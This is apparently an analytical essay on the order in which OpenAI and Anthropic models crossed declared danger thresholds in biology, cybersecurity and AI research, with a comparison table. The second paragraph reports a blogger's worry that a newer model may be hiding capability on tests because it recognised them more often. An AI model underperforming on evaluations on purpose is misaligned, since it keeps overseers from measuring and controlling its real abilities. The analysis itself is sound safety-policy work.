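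Some of these orders follow from definitions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model can reach High by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It can reach Critical by inventing and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. A model that can do this can almost certainly carry out the easier attacks too, so predicting that High will come first takes no forecasting skill. The definitions also don't establish how long the gap will be, and one new model could reach both levels at once.

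The order of OpenAI's High and Critical levels in biology is an empirical claim. High means helping people with basic training create known threats, while one route to Critical is helping experts develop dangerous new ones. A model could be very good at design but poor at guiding a beginner through laboratory work. Scores for the two levels can also move in opposite directions. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's newer model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for High and slightly better on those for Critical. The changes are small, and thezvi worries that the newer model may be hiding some of its ability, since it showed more signs of recognising tests.

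Anthropic's checkpoint provides a rough test of how early a warning can come. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 passed a two-hour horizon in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026. In November 2026, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy seemed to have already been crossed. If so, the warning came 9 to 15 months early.

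But the result depends on which tasks count. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the real two-to-four-hour tasks and about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour ones. If Anthropic's agents did about as well, a model could speed up research dramatically before it could reliably do a wide range of such tasks, and the warning would come too late. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since 2024, and Cotra's reading is not a declaration by the company.

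### Did two developers see the same sequence?

The dates on which OpenAI and Anthropic declared that their models had reached dangerous thresholds offer another small test.

| Threshold | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons | July 2025 (ChatGPT agent), as a precaution | May 2025 (Claude Opus 4), as a precaution |
| Cybersecurity, High | February 2026 (GPT-5.3-Codex), as a precaution | No formal threshold in its 2025 policy |
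| Cybersecurity, Critical | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | No formal threshold in its 2025 policy |
| Speeding up AI research | After September 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | By November 2026, on Cotra's reading |

Biology came before AI research at both companies. This is the only pair that can be compared, and a random guess at the order would have been right half the time. The comparison is also imperfect because OpenAI's High threshold for AI research, roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, is lower than dramatic acceleration. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model above the High threshold that OpenAI has released, but the company may have had one internally before.

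A precautionary declaration records when a developer can no longer rule a capability out, not when the model gained it. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 was over its biology threshold, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of the capability in ChatGPT agent. Developers reach that point early for dangers that are hard to test. They can't safely test whether a novice would succeed in making a weapon with a model's help, but they can much more easily let a model attack a computer system built for the purpose. Biology may therefore have come first partly because its tests leave more doubt. The two dates are also hardly independent, because OpenAI made its decision two months after Anthropic had publicly made a similar one.
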